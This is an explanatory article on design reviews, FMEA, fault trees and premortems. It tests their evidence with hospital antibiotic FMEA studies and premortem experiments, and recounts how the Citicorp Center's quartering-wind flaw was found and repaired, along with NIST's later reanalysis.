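# Reviewing plans and designs for failures that appear only in execution

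## Design reviews, FMEA and premortems: how they work

In a design review, people examine the documents describing a design before anyone builds it. A plan review does the same for a plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers review bridges, aircraft and medical devices, programmers review changes to code, and military staffs and governments review operations and policies. Approval is the decision, after a review, to let the design or plan go ahead. Reviews catch many mistakes while fixing them still means changing a drawing rather than a girder. Yet designs that competent people examined and approved have failed, sometimes within minutes of starting up. Some of these failures appear only in execution, meaning that the documents under review do not show them and they surface when people build, install or use the design, or carry out the plan.

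### What reviewers see, and what they approve

Spacecraft design reviews are among the most heavily documented. NASA's (2023) engineering rules require a series of reviews, including a critical design review after detailed design and before full-scale manufacture. The reviewers have specifications detailed enough to build from, schematics, engineering analyses, descriptions of how the subsystems connect, assembly and test plans, operating limits, and cost and schedule estimates. They also have a list of every single point failure, meaning an element whose failure alone would lose the mission's objectives, the hardware or the crew, with a reason for accepting each one.

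Most reviewers have far less to work with. A programmer reviewing a colleague's change usually sees the altered lines, a note on their purpose and the results of some automated tests. A policy reviewer may have a memo, a budget, a timetable and assumptions about how other people will behave, several of them unwritten.

Reviewers who approve a design are judging documents and work still to come, so their approval is a narrower claim than "this will work". At the critical design review, NASA asks for a design "expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins", a comprehensive approach to testing, and risks that the project understands and has credibly assessed. AFLCMC's *Critical Design Review Checklist* (2018), which the US Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center wrote for its business software programmes, includes the question of whether the detailed design satisfies the requirements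 "as disclosed". NASA also expects tests of materials and engineering units by this stage, but a test report describes only what one test article did under the conditions of the test.

In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) explain that decisions rest on a model of reality, so a gross error in the model carries over into the decision. They call a decision correct if the information available at the time supported it, and good if it turned out well. By that definition, reviewers can correctly approve the design of a bridge that later collapses.

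The failures an analyst can find depend on where they draw the boundary of the system. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a telephone. The system might be only the instrument on the desk, or it might also include the jack in the wall, the line to the pole, or the whole country's switching equipment. An analyst who stops at the jack will not find static that originates at the pole, however careful they are.

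### FMEA

A failure mode is a particular way a part, step or system can fail. A valve, for instance, can stick open or closed. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), reviewers list how each part or step can fail, one at a time, and what would happen as a result.

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out the classic version for hardware. The analysts define the system and what counts as its failure, then draw block diagrams of how its parts depend on each other. For each part, they list every failure mode they can predict and trace its effects on the part, the next level up and the whole system. They grade the worst consequence and note how an operator would detect the failure and what would compensate for it. They then propose a correction and record whatever they could not design out. The standard lists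 typical failure modes as prompts: the part operates too early, fails to operate when it should, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output, or produces degraded output.

Many organisations also score each failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the version that hospitals use. A team scores each failure, usually out of ten, for severity (how bad the result could be), probability (how likely the failure is) and detectability (how likely someone is to notice it, with a high score for a failure that is hard to notice). The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number. Here is an invented row for the float switch that starts a drainage pump in the basement of a house.

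| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Float switch; starts the pump when water rises in the pit |
| Failure mode | Sticks in the "off" position |
| Likely cause | Grit in the hinge |
| Effects | Switch gives no signal; pump does not start; basement floods |
| Detection and existing protection | Nobody notices until the floor is wet; no backup |
| Severity | 8 |
| Probability | 3 |
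| Detectability | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 |
| Proposed action | Fit a water alarm |

If the alarm lowers the detectability score from 8 to 2, the number falls from 192 to 48, and the team moves on to the next row. The number is only a rough guide to what to fix first. A trivial leak that happens often and goes unnoticed might score 3 × 8 × 8, also 192, though few homeowners would rank it equal to a flood. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores because they are only rankings. A severity score of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

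The method keeps the analysis finite by requiring the analyst to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system", in the Department of Defense's words. There are two exceptions. If a failure can't be detected, the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure. If there is a backup, the analyst must consider it together with the failure that called for it. The standard also excludes software.

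### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls this event the top event. The analyst writes its immediate causes beneath it and joins them with an AND gate if the event needs all of them, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, until reaching events that need no further breakdown.

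Suppose the homeowner adds a second pump that runs on a battery. The tree for a flood during heavy rain is then short:

basement floods = main pump fails AND (battery is flat OR backup pump jams)

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This tree has two: main pump and battery, or main pump and backup pump. A single failure no longer floods the basement. If the main pump fails in 1 storm out of 100, the battery is flat in 1 out of 20 and the backup pump jams in 1 out of 50, the two combinations have probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000, which add up to 7 floods in 10,000 storms.

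That calculation is right only if the failures are independent. Both pumps sit in the same pit, and if one load of silt can jam them both, the chance of losing both is about the chance of such a load arriving. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn of this problem for any cut set made up of similar parts, such as several identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect can disable them all at once.

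Working backwards saves a lot of labour because the analyst never looks at combinations that don't lead to the top event. The analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, and Stamatelatos and colleagues report that these gave a complete overview of the system. But somebody has to think of the top event first. Even then, Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, a tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic.

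### The premortem

Engineers developed FMEA and fault trees for hardware. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. In a premortem, the team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why, which requires no diagram.

Klein (2007) describes the premortem procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The team is first briefed on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends the next few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason, and the rounds continue until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

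In an ordinary critique, reviewers ask what might go wrong. In Klein's premortem, they assume the plan has failed and ask what did go wrong, so that naming a weakness no longer looks like disloyalty. One of Klein's cases concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops in the field and would run for hours when users needed quick answers. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. As it did here, a premortem draws out what people already know or can imagine. Participants can also describe three things going wrong together, which an FMEA worksheet has no row for. However, the procedure doesn't require anyone to work through the parts one by one.

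### What the one-at-a-time rule leaves out

An FMEA of a machine with 100 parts, each with 3 failure modes, has 300 rows, one for each single failure. There are 4,950 ways to choose 2 of the parts, and each pair can fail together in 9 ways, which makes 44,550 double failures. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 parts, and each set of three can fail together in 27 ways, which makes 4,365,900 triple failures. An analyst who spent one minute on each failure would need 5 hours for the singles, about 19 working weeks for the doubles and about 36 years for the triples.

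Some of those pairs matter a good deal. Stamatelatos and colleagues analyze a small fuel system with two parallel lines, each with two valves in a row, where each valve can stick open or closed. None of the 8 single failures cuts off the fuel or makes it impossible to shut off. But of the 24 pairs of failures in different valves, four cut off the fuel and two make it impossible to shut off. To catch such pairs, they list every pair in a table they call a double failure matrix. This works well for four valves, but for 100 parts the table would again need 44,550 entries. Software can go through more combinations than a person can, but somebody still has to limit which ones it considers.

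Engineers have a good reason for leaving out pairs of failures, because independent failures rarely coincide. In another example from the same handbook, two amplifiers share a job and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The other amplifier can cover for nine failures in ten, and the handbook treats the rest as fatal to the system. Single failures therefore bring the system down with a probability of 2 in 10,000. The system also goes down if both amplifiers fail at once in the way that would be harmless alone, but the probability of that is about 8 in 10 million, some 250 times smaller. Reviewers with limited time should therefore focus on single failures. But this reasoning holds only if the failures are independent, which they are not when a power surge reaches both amplifiers.

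All of these counts cover only broken parts. A machine can also cause harm when every part is working, and a list of part failures does not include such cases. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that they are a growing share of the problem. Software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, rather than by wearing out. Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is therefore a search for control actions that are unsafe in some context, even when no part is broken.

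### Five ways to fail only in execution

Parts that work as designed can still interact badly. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, and the cars would not restart after the crossing because the ferries had moved them. An FMEA of the device would have had rows for failing to stop a thief and for activating by mistake, but neither covers what happened on the ferries, where the device worked as designed.

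The design can face conditions its makers didn't plan for. A phone that runs all day in an office shuts down after an hour on a ski slope because the cold reduces its battery capacity.

People can use a product in ways its designer did not anticipate, such as standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb.

The plan or design that people carry out can differ from the one the reviewers examined. For example, the instructions for a bookcase call for a bracket that holds it to the wall, but the buyer leaves the bracket in the box and the bookcase tips over.

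People can also react to the plan itself. For example, when a radio station recommends a back road to avoid a traffic jam, so many drivers may take it that the back road jams too.

These five ways overlap. The ferry failure also involved conditions that nobody expected, since the device's designer assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen. But the five differ in how much a careful reviewer could have done about them. A reviewer could have foreseen the ferry problem without an experiment, by thinking of ferries. The bracket left in the box is a harder case, because the mistake did not exist when the reviewer read the instructions, and the reviewer could at most have asked for a check on the finished bookcase. With the back road, a reviewer could have guessed that drivers would respond, but hardly how many. The practical question for any design or plan up for approval is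 therefore which possible failures a better reviewer could catch from the documents, and which will appear only when somebody runs something, such as a prototype, a simulation or a trial with a few users.

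## How FMEA and premortems perform when tested

If FMEA brings out most of what could go wrong in a process, two teams that analyse the same process separately should list largely the same failures. Shebl and colleagues tested this in 2009 at two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. The process was the treatment of adult patients with vancomycin and gentamicin, two intravenous antibiotics. Both can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff have to keep measuring the level in the blood and adjusting the dose.

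### Two teams, 17 failures in common

Each team had seven members and held four 90-minute meetings. Shebl (2010) lists the members in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the doctoral thesis behind the published papers. The first team had two consultant microbiologists, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager and a laboratory manager. The second had a respiratory consultant, four pharmacists and two nurses. Their backgrounds probably influenced how they mapped the process. The team with the laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

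Each team identified 50 failures, and only 17 were common to both. Shebl reports this overlap as 17 out of 100, or 17%, but that total counts every shared failure twice. The teams identified 83 different failures and shared about 20% of them. A hospital that had convened only one of the teams would have missed 33 failures that the other team identified.

The teams also disagreed on the risk priority number for each of the 17 shared failures, and the second team's numbers added up to nearly four times the first team's.

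| Failure on both lists | First team's number | Second team's number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug not in stock | 16 | 210 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the blood results | 168 | 280 |

The two teams also ranked the failures differently, which matters more than if one team had scored everything higher, because the ranking sets the priorities. No failure was in both teams' top five. The first team estimated that a dose was given at the wrong time once every six months to a year, and the second estimated once every three or four days. The first team also gave its lowest score to giving the drug to the wrong patient, a failure most patients would rank higher.

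### What neither team listed

Comparing two lists cannot reveal what both teams missed. For that, Shebl and colleagues turned to the trust's own database of reported incidents, where they found 22 relevant cases from three years. Thirteen were of kinds that the teams had listed. The other nine were not, and seven of those were omitted doses: a patient was due an antibiotic and did not get it. In the remaining two, the drug chart gave the wrong route for the medicine. (The thesis counts 23 relevant incidents, with the same nine missing from the lists.)

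An omitted dose is an ordinary failure. The teams had listed several possible causes, such as a drug being out of stock or a nurse not hearing about a new prescription, but they had no row for the omission itself. The US Department of Defense's FMEA standard includes a prompt for a part that "fails to operate when it should", and a team that had applied it to every step would probably have thought of an omitted dose.

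Nine out of 22 is an unreliable measure of how much the teams missed, because hospital staff report few of the incidents that occur. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. If nurses report missed doses more readily than miscalculated ones, omitted doses will also be over-represented among the reports. Still, 14 experienced people left out failures that staff in the same trust had already encountered and recorded.

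The teams' scores also did poorly when compared with the database, as they were almost unrelated to the ratings in its incident reports. The thesis gives correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability. The 2012 paper gives 0.42 and 0.77, but these appear to be a mistake, because they are almost identical to the p-values in the thesis, which measure how easily chance could have produced a result.

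This is partly because someone who reports an incident has usually seen that the patient came to little harm, whereas an FMEA team is imagining what could happen. If a team rates a wrong dose 7 out of 10 for severity, one patient who happened to avoid serious harm doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

### How many failures were there to find?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between two lists. Shebl and colleagues did not make this calculation, so applying it to the antibiotic study is only an illustration.

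The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. Suppose that it was just as good at finding failures in general. Its own 50 would then be 34% of all the failures there were:

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The teams found 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither listed.

The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of and that the teams find failures independently. In practice, both teams will list the obvious failures and probably miss the obscure ones. Suppose a process has 40 obvious failures, of which each team finds 60%, and 260 obscure ones, of which each team finds 10%. Each team will list 24 obvious failures and 26 obscure ones, for a total of 50. The expected overlap is 17, made up of about 14 obvious failures and 3 obscure ones. These figures match those from the hospitals, but the true total is 300, twice the estimate. The formula underestimates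 by more when the teams are more likely to miss the same failures. It also leaves out any failure that nobody in the trust would think of, however many teams it convened.

The estimate may also be too high if teams with different expertise searched different parts of the process, because their lists would overlap less. Matching the two lists also takes judgment. Shebl paired "not checking" the results of a bacterial culture before treatment with not sending a sample for culture, and sometimes matched one failure on one list with two or three on the other. If a stricter reader accepted only 14 matches, the estimate would rise to 179. Which failures are missing matters most, though, since a single missing row, for omitted doses, accounted for 7 of the 22 incidents.

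### What goes wrong when teams multiply the scores

The objection that the three scores are only rankings has practical consequences. In the basement example, a flood (8 × 3 × 8) and a trivial leak (3 × 8 × 8) both came to 192. If the team decides it scored severity slightly too low and adds one point to each, the leak rises to 256 but the flood only to 216, so the leak now comes first. Shebl and colleagues take this point from an earlier critique by Bowles, who also noted that the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers.

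The order can even depend on how the scale is numbered. In an invented example, a tenfold overdose scores 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 and a late dose scores 4 × 7 × 5 = 140, so the team deals with the late dose first. If the late dose's grade of harm were numbered 3 instead of 4 on the severity scale, the late dose would score 105 and the overdose would come first, with no change in the team's judgment of either failure.

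Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. The antibiotic teams spent 42 hours each. Two teams like these could work separately and then merge their lists in less staff time than one typical FMEA, and this would at least show how much one team can miss.

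### The premortem's 30%

Arguments for the premortem often start with a statistic from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein cited the study in the article that popularized the method, and wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The experiment does not support the word "correctly", because Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

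In 2017 the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members are contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommended premortems to the whole department. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks, but the figure came from a count of reasons, not a measure of how well people spot risks.

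### Confidence, reasons and results

A premortem could make people less sure of a plan, lead them to think of more or better reasons for failure, or prevent failures. The evidence is strongest for the first effect.

In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 university students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. As *The premortem* recounts, imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought up solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Students who imagined failure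 lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working alone or in groups made no detectable difference.

Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so a premortem probably pushes them in the right direction. But nobody carried out the lockdown or the password change, so it is unknown whether the students' lower ratings were more or less accurate.

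Gallop and colleagues came closer to testing whether the reasons were good. Their 2016 experiment, which *The premortem* also describes, involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse, so that it could detonate near a target instead of having to hit it. The experimenters trained some teams in the premortem and the others in ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams produced more risks that scored well on both. They also named more of the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario.

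That last measure is the most useful, because it compares a list with a failure that actually happened. But it comes from a single case, and 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation on the same comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better than brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

The results are less consistent when the premortem is compared with a stronger alternative. At Michigan Technological University in 2017, 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst-case scenario. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions, but of different kinds. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Part of its benefit may therefore come from thinking hard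 about failure, however the question is worded.

Teams may not act on the risks they identify in a premortem. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project to make a computer game. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. One of their main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler.

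*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a possible reason for such inaction. Across four studies with 2,345 people, participants forecast basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success, but they also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants judged their own prospects alone, whereas Klein's procedure includes colleagues and a project manager, who might not accept bad luck as an explanation. Even so, the result suggests that lower confidence alone may not show that a premortem has worked.

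The most direct evidence on prevention comes from another of the 2017 experiments at Michigan Technological University. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets planned and carried out six timed field exercises, using a premortem for three of the exercises and a standard military plan review for the other three. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less, and took no longer to plan or finish. The result is encouraging, and the experiment is unusual because the teams carried out their plans. But a short exercise gives quick feedback and has few hidden parts, so it doesn't represent projects like building a bridge or new software well.

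### What an incomplete list is good for

Both methods do more than produce a list. Before listing any failures, the antibiotic teams had to map how a patient gets the drug, from the decision to treat to the decision to stop. A researcher who shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks and spent two days in the laboratories drew a separate map with the same main steps. Shebl and colleagues conclude that it is useful for doctors, nurses and pharmacists to map a process together, and that they can discuss its potential failures without scoring them. They also warn that teams may focus on reducing the score instead of the danger to patients.

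Klein similarly argues that a premortem makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. That would help even with problems nobody had listed, but the experiments on confidence and reasons do not test it. Keysor and colleagues asked students how well they understood the plan. The students' ratings fell more after a premortem than in the other groups, perhaps because they had noticed how much they did not know, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

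Experience at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina suggests following a premortem with a review of each project activity. Project teams there held 39 premortems, which took about three hours each and produced 32 risks on average. On the projects that later compiled a full risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem. The teams found the other 112 later, when they went through the project activity by activity. EFCOG found that the later entries included about the same proportion of serious risks as the earlier ones, and advises teams to do both. However, the 74% is a share of the risks that people thought of, and does not show how many of the projects' eventual problems were among them.

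FMEA teams reviewing an established process can also learn from records of past failures. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving them the hospital's incident reports and audits, and a team that had read the trust's database would have quickly found the omitted doses. Designers of a new kind of building or machine have no such records.

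## Citicorp Center: the wind load found after construction

Citicorp Center in New York was a new kind of building when it opened in 1977, so its engineers had no past failures of similar buildings to learn from. Within a year, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, calculated that a storm of a strength New York could expect about once every 16 years might knock it down, and welders strengthened it at night in the late summer of 1978. Four decades later, engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed a similar tower and concluded that winds blowing toward its corners, which LeMessurier had feared, were less dangerous than winds blowing straight at its faces.

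### A tower on four legs

A church owned one corner of the site and agreed to sell if the bank built it a new church on the same corner. To make room, LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, raised the 59-storey tower on four nine-storey legs, with one at the middle of each side. The corners of the tower jut out 72 feet beyond the legs.

*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the danger public, describes a frame of 48 diagonal braces behind the aluminium skin, arranged as giant chevrons in six tiers of eight. The braces carry loads from the corners of each tier to a column in the middle of each side, which stands on one of the legs. The frame was light, with 25,000 tons of steel compared with 60,000 in the Empire State Building. Because a light tower sways more, LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper, a concrete block of about 400 tons that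 floats on a film of oil near the top and moves against the sway. *William J. LeMessurier* (Henige, 2017), a tribute from the National Academy of Engineering, reports that the damper cut the acceleration people upstairs would feel by 38%. LeMessurier intended the damper for comfort, not safety, and it needed electricity to work.

New York's building code required engineers to check winds blowing squarely against a face. It did not mention quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two faces at once. Kremer (2002) points out in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* that an earlier version of the code, in force until 1968, had required buildings to resist wind "from any direction". Kremer, the main critic of the heroic version of the story, also gathered accounts from two of LeMessurier's senior colleagues. Robert McNamara recalled that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early on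 and decided that they did not govern the design. Stanley Goldstein, who ran the New York office, said that engineers always considered them for tall buildings, and that the unusual frame "made it seem obvious" that a tower able to withstand face winds could withstand these too. Both men were speaking long afterwards, and hindsight bias may have affected what they remembered as normal practice.

### From welds to bolts

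LeMessurier's drawings specified full-penetration welds where lengths of brace met. Such a weld fills the whole thickness of the joint and makes it as strong as the steel on either side. Bethlehem Steel, which was building the frame, thought the welds were stronger than necessary and offered to use bolts instead, which would save $250,000. LeMessurier's New York office accepted on 1 August 1974.

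Bethlehem designed the bolted joints to carry the loads that LeMessurier's firm had calculated, and the firm's engineers reviewed the change by checking and approving the detailed drawings. Kremer writes that the bolts were entirely adequate for those loads. *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), the American Society of Civil Engineers' review of Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation*, notes that the request for the change would have been "perfectly reasonable" for a normal building.

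But the welds had largely protected the tower against errors in the wind load figure, a function nobody had written down. Henige explains that LeMessurier's team had sized the braces to keep the tower stiff, which made them stronger than the wind required. A full weld carries all of that spare strength across the joint, whereas a bolted joint is only as strong as the designer's load figure calls for. The change to bolts therefore made the tower's safety depend on that figure being right.

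LeMessurier said that he learned of the bolts only in May 1978, when a possible contractor's complaint about the cost of welding for two towers in Pittsburgh prompted him to call New York and ask how well the Citicorp welds had gone. McNamara, however, told Kremer that he had taken the proposal to LeMessurier, that they had done calculations on it together, and that the Cambridge office had approved the idea before New York approved the details. Greenburg also interviewed an engineer from the New York firm that shared the job, who likewise holds LeMessurier's firm responsible for the switch, according to *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record.

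### How 40% became 160%

In June 1978 a student called LeMessurier with questions about the tower. While preparing a lecture on it for his Harvard class, LeMessurier calculated how a quartering wind would affect the braces. The force rose by 40% in half of them and, according to Holland (2025) in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, fell to zero in the other half.

Simple geometry gives the same pattern. Suppose a steady wind blowing straight at either of two adjacent faces puts a force of 100 units in a brace. If the same wind blows at the corner between them, its component in each of those two directions produces a force of about 71. In half the braces the two forces add up to about 141, and in the other half they cancel.

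The braces themselves could take an extra 40%. The bolts were in more trouble, because the building's weight presses each joint together while the wind tries to pull it apart, and the bolts have to hold only the difference. If wind tension is 100 and the weight offsets 75 of it:

face wind: 100 − 75 = 25

quartering wind: 140 − 75 = 65

The weight stays the same however hard the wind blows, so the bolts have to hold 65 instead of 25, an increase of 160%, which is the figure in Morgenstern's article. The closer the weight comes to balancing the wind, the larger the percentage increase. If the weight offset 90, the same 40% increase would multiply the load on the bolts by five.

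The American Institute of Steel Construction's rule for joints in columns included a safety margin for this sensitivity. When LeMessurier flew to New York on 24 July, he found that his team had checked the bolts for face winds only and had classed the braces as trusses, which the rule exempted. As an illustration, if a rule let engineers count only three-quarters of the helpful weight, the offset would fall from 75 to about 56, and the bolts would have to hold 44 instead of 25. They would still fall short of 65, but by 21 instead of 40.

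According to Holland, LeMessurier also found that his engineers had miscalculated how much of the wind load the building's weight would offset. He concluded that each splice, which had four bolts, needed 14.

None of these decisions looks reckless on its own. The code allowed engineers to check only winds blowing straight at the building's faces, bolts were normal practice, and "truss" is a natural word for a diagonal brace. An FMEA might well have listed a broken splice with the highest severity score, but the team would have based the probability score on the same load calculation and rated it very low. When Bethlehem proposed the bolts, the useful check was to ask how much the welds could carry beyond the calculated load and then recalculate the joints for wind from every direction, which an engineer could have done on paper in 1974.

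### The sixteen-year storm

Two days after his visit to New York, LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, who had tested models of the tower in a wind tunnel in Ontario during its design. Davenport's team told him that his 40% figure was right in theory but could be higher in a real storm, when the building would vibrate. They calculated the forces on each structural member, with and without the damper. LeMessurier then went through the results joint by joint at his summer house in Maine and found that the weakest was at the thirtieth floor. He judged that its failure would bring down the whole tower.

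LeMessurier compared the strength of that joint with New York's weather records. Without the damper, a storm strong enough to break it would come about once in 16 years. With the damper running, the interval was 55 years in Morgenstern's account and 50 in ASCE's, but a bad storm might well cut off the damper's electricity. According to Holland, LeMessurier later wrote that the unrepaired tower had been certain to come down before 2000. His own figures imply a lower probability. Over the 22 years to 2000, a yearly risk of 1 in 16 adds up to about 76%, and a risk of 1 in 55 to about 33%, though either would be intolerable for an occupied skyscraper.

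LeMessurier told the insurers' lawyers on 1 August and Citicorp the next day. To fix the problem, welders would cover more than 200 bolted joints with steel plates two inches thick. Carpenters built plywood enclosures round the joints each evening, welders worked from eight until four, and cleaners cleared up before the office staff arrived. The bank installed emergency generators for the damper, hired weather forecasters, and worked with the city and the Red Cross on plans to evacuate the neighbourhood. City officials heard the full story on 8 August. The public heard that engineers had recommended some extra welding and that there was "no danger", and then a strike closed the city's main newspapers. On 1 September the work was still unfinished and Hurricane Ella was heading for New York, though LeMessurier reckoned that the repaired joints and the damper could by then withstand a 200-year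 storm. Ella turned out to sea. When the welders finished in October, the tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper.

### Which student?

Morgenstern wrote that the caller was an engineering student from New Jersey whose name had been lost, and whose professor thought LeMessurier had put the columns in the wrong place. Many people later identified the caller as Diane Hartley, who was writing a thesis on the tower at Princeton in 1978. In an addendum to the Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*, Caroline Whitbeck recounts that Hartley got plans and calculations from Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, and thought it odd that no second engineer had initialled them. Hartley calculated that quartering winds produced much higher stresses than face winds (42% higher, in Holland's account) and asked for the firm's own figures, which never arrived. Weinstein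 assured her that the building was safe, and she quoted him in the thesis alongside calculations that contradicted him. She told Holland that she had been trying to figure out why she was wrong.

It was Lee DeCarolis, not Hartley, who spoke to LeMessurier. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis writes that he was a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology whose professor had doubts about the columns, and that LeMessurier left for a meeting and called back half an hour later. Most of this fits Morgenstern's version, although the caller there is an engineering student. In a recording used by the podcast 99% Invisible, LeMessurier recalled a male caller from New Jersey and added, "I think he was an architectural student". But DeCarolis says he knew nothing about quartering winds or bolts.

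DeCarolis was therefore probably the caller LeMessurier remembered. Hartley had done the relevant calculation and taken it to Weinstein, but it is not known whether he passed her concern on. Greenburg concludes that both students influenced what followed.

Hartley's 42% and LeMessurier's 40% are both very close to the 41% that comes from treating the wind as a steady push and splitting it into two directions. Hartley and LeMessurier probably both made that simplification. If so, their figures would agree whether or not it is sound, so Hartley's does not independently confirm LeMessurier's.

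### The NIST reanalysis

When wind strikes the face of a square tower, swirls of air break away from the sides and rock the building at right angles to the wind. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) set out to include this effect in a new analysis of the Citicorp Center case. They write that no case since the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse had captured engineers' attention as much.

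They used wind tunnel measurements from Tokyo Polytechnic University, where sensors all over a model of similar proportions had recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. From these they calculated how a tower with a frame like Citicorp's would respond at each of the 30,000 instants, first with the wind against a face and then with the same wind against a corner. The overturning moment, in giganewton-metres (GN·m), measures the wind's tipping effect on the building. The figures for the braces are the share of each brace's capacity used by wind and weight together, with 1 as the limit.

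| Peak value | Face wind | Corner wind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment along the wind (GN·m) | 5.35 | 4.31 | −19% |
| Overturning moment across the wind (GN·m) | 6.01 | 2.90 | −52% |
| Combined overturning moment (GN·m) | 6.58 | 4.35 | −34% |
| Brace in the lowest tier | 0.721 | 0.529 | −27% |
| Brace in the third tier | 0.818 | 0.611 | −25% |
| Brace in the fifth tier | 0.728 | 0.541 | −26% |

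The corner wind was milder than the face wind on every measure. This is partly because a face wind rocks the tower from side to side even more than it pushes it backwards, so a calculation that counts only the push underestimates face winds. The face wind's two peaks in the table, 5.35 and 6.01, came at different times, so the combined moment never exceeded 6.58. If they had coincided, it would have been about 8.05. Duthinh writes in an article for Engineers Ireland that the results surprised the team, who spent considerable time checking them.

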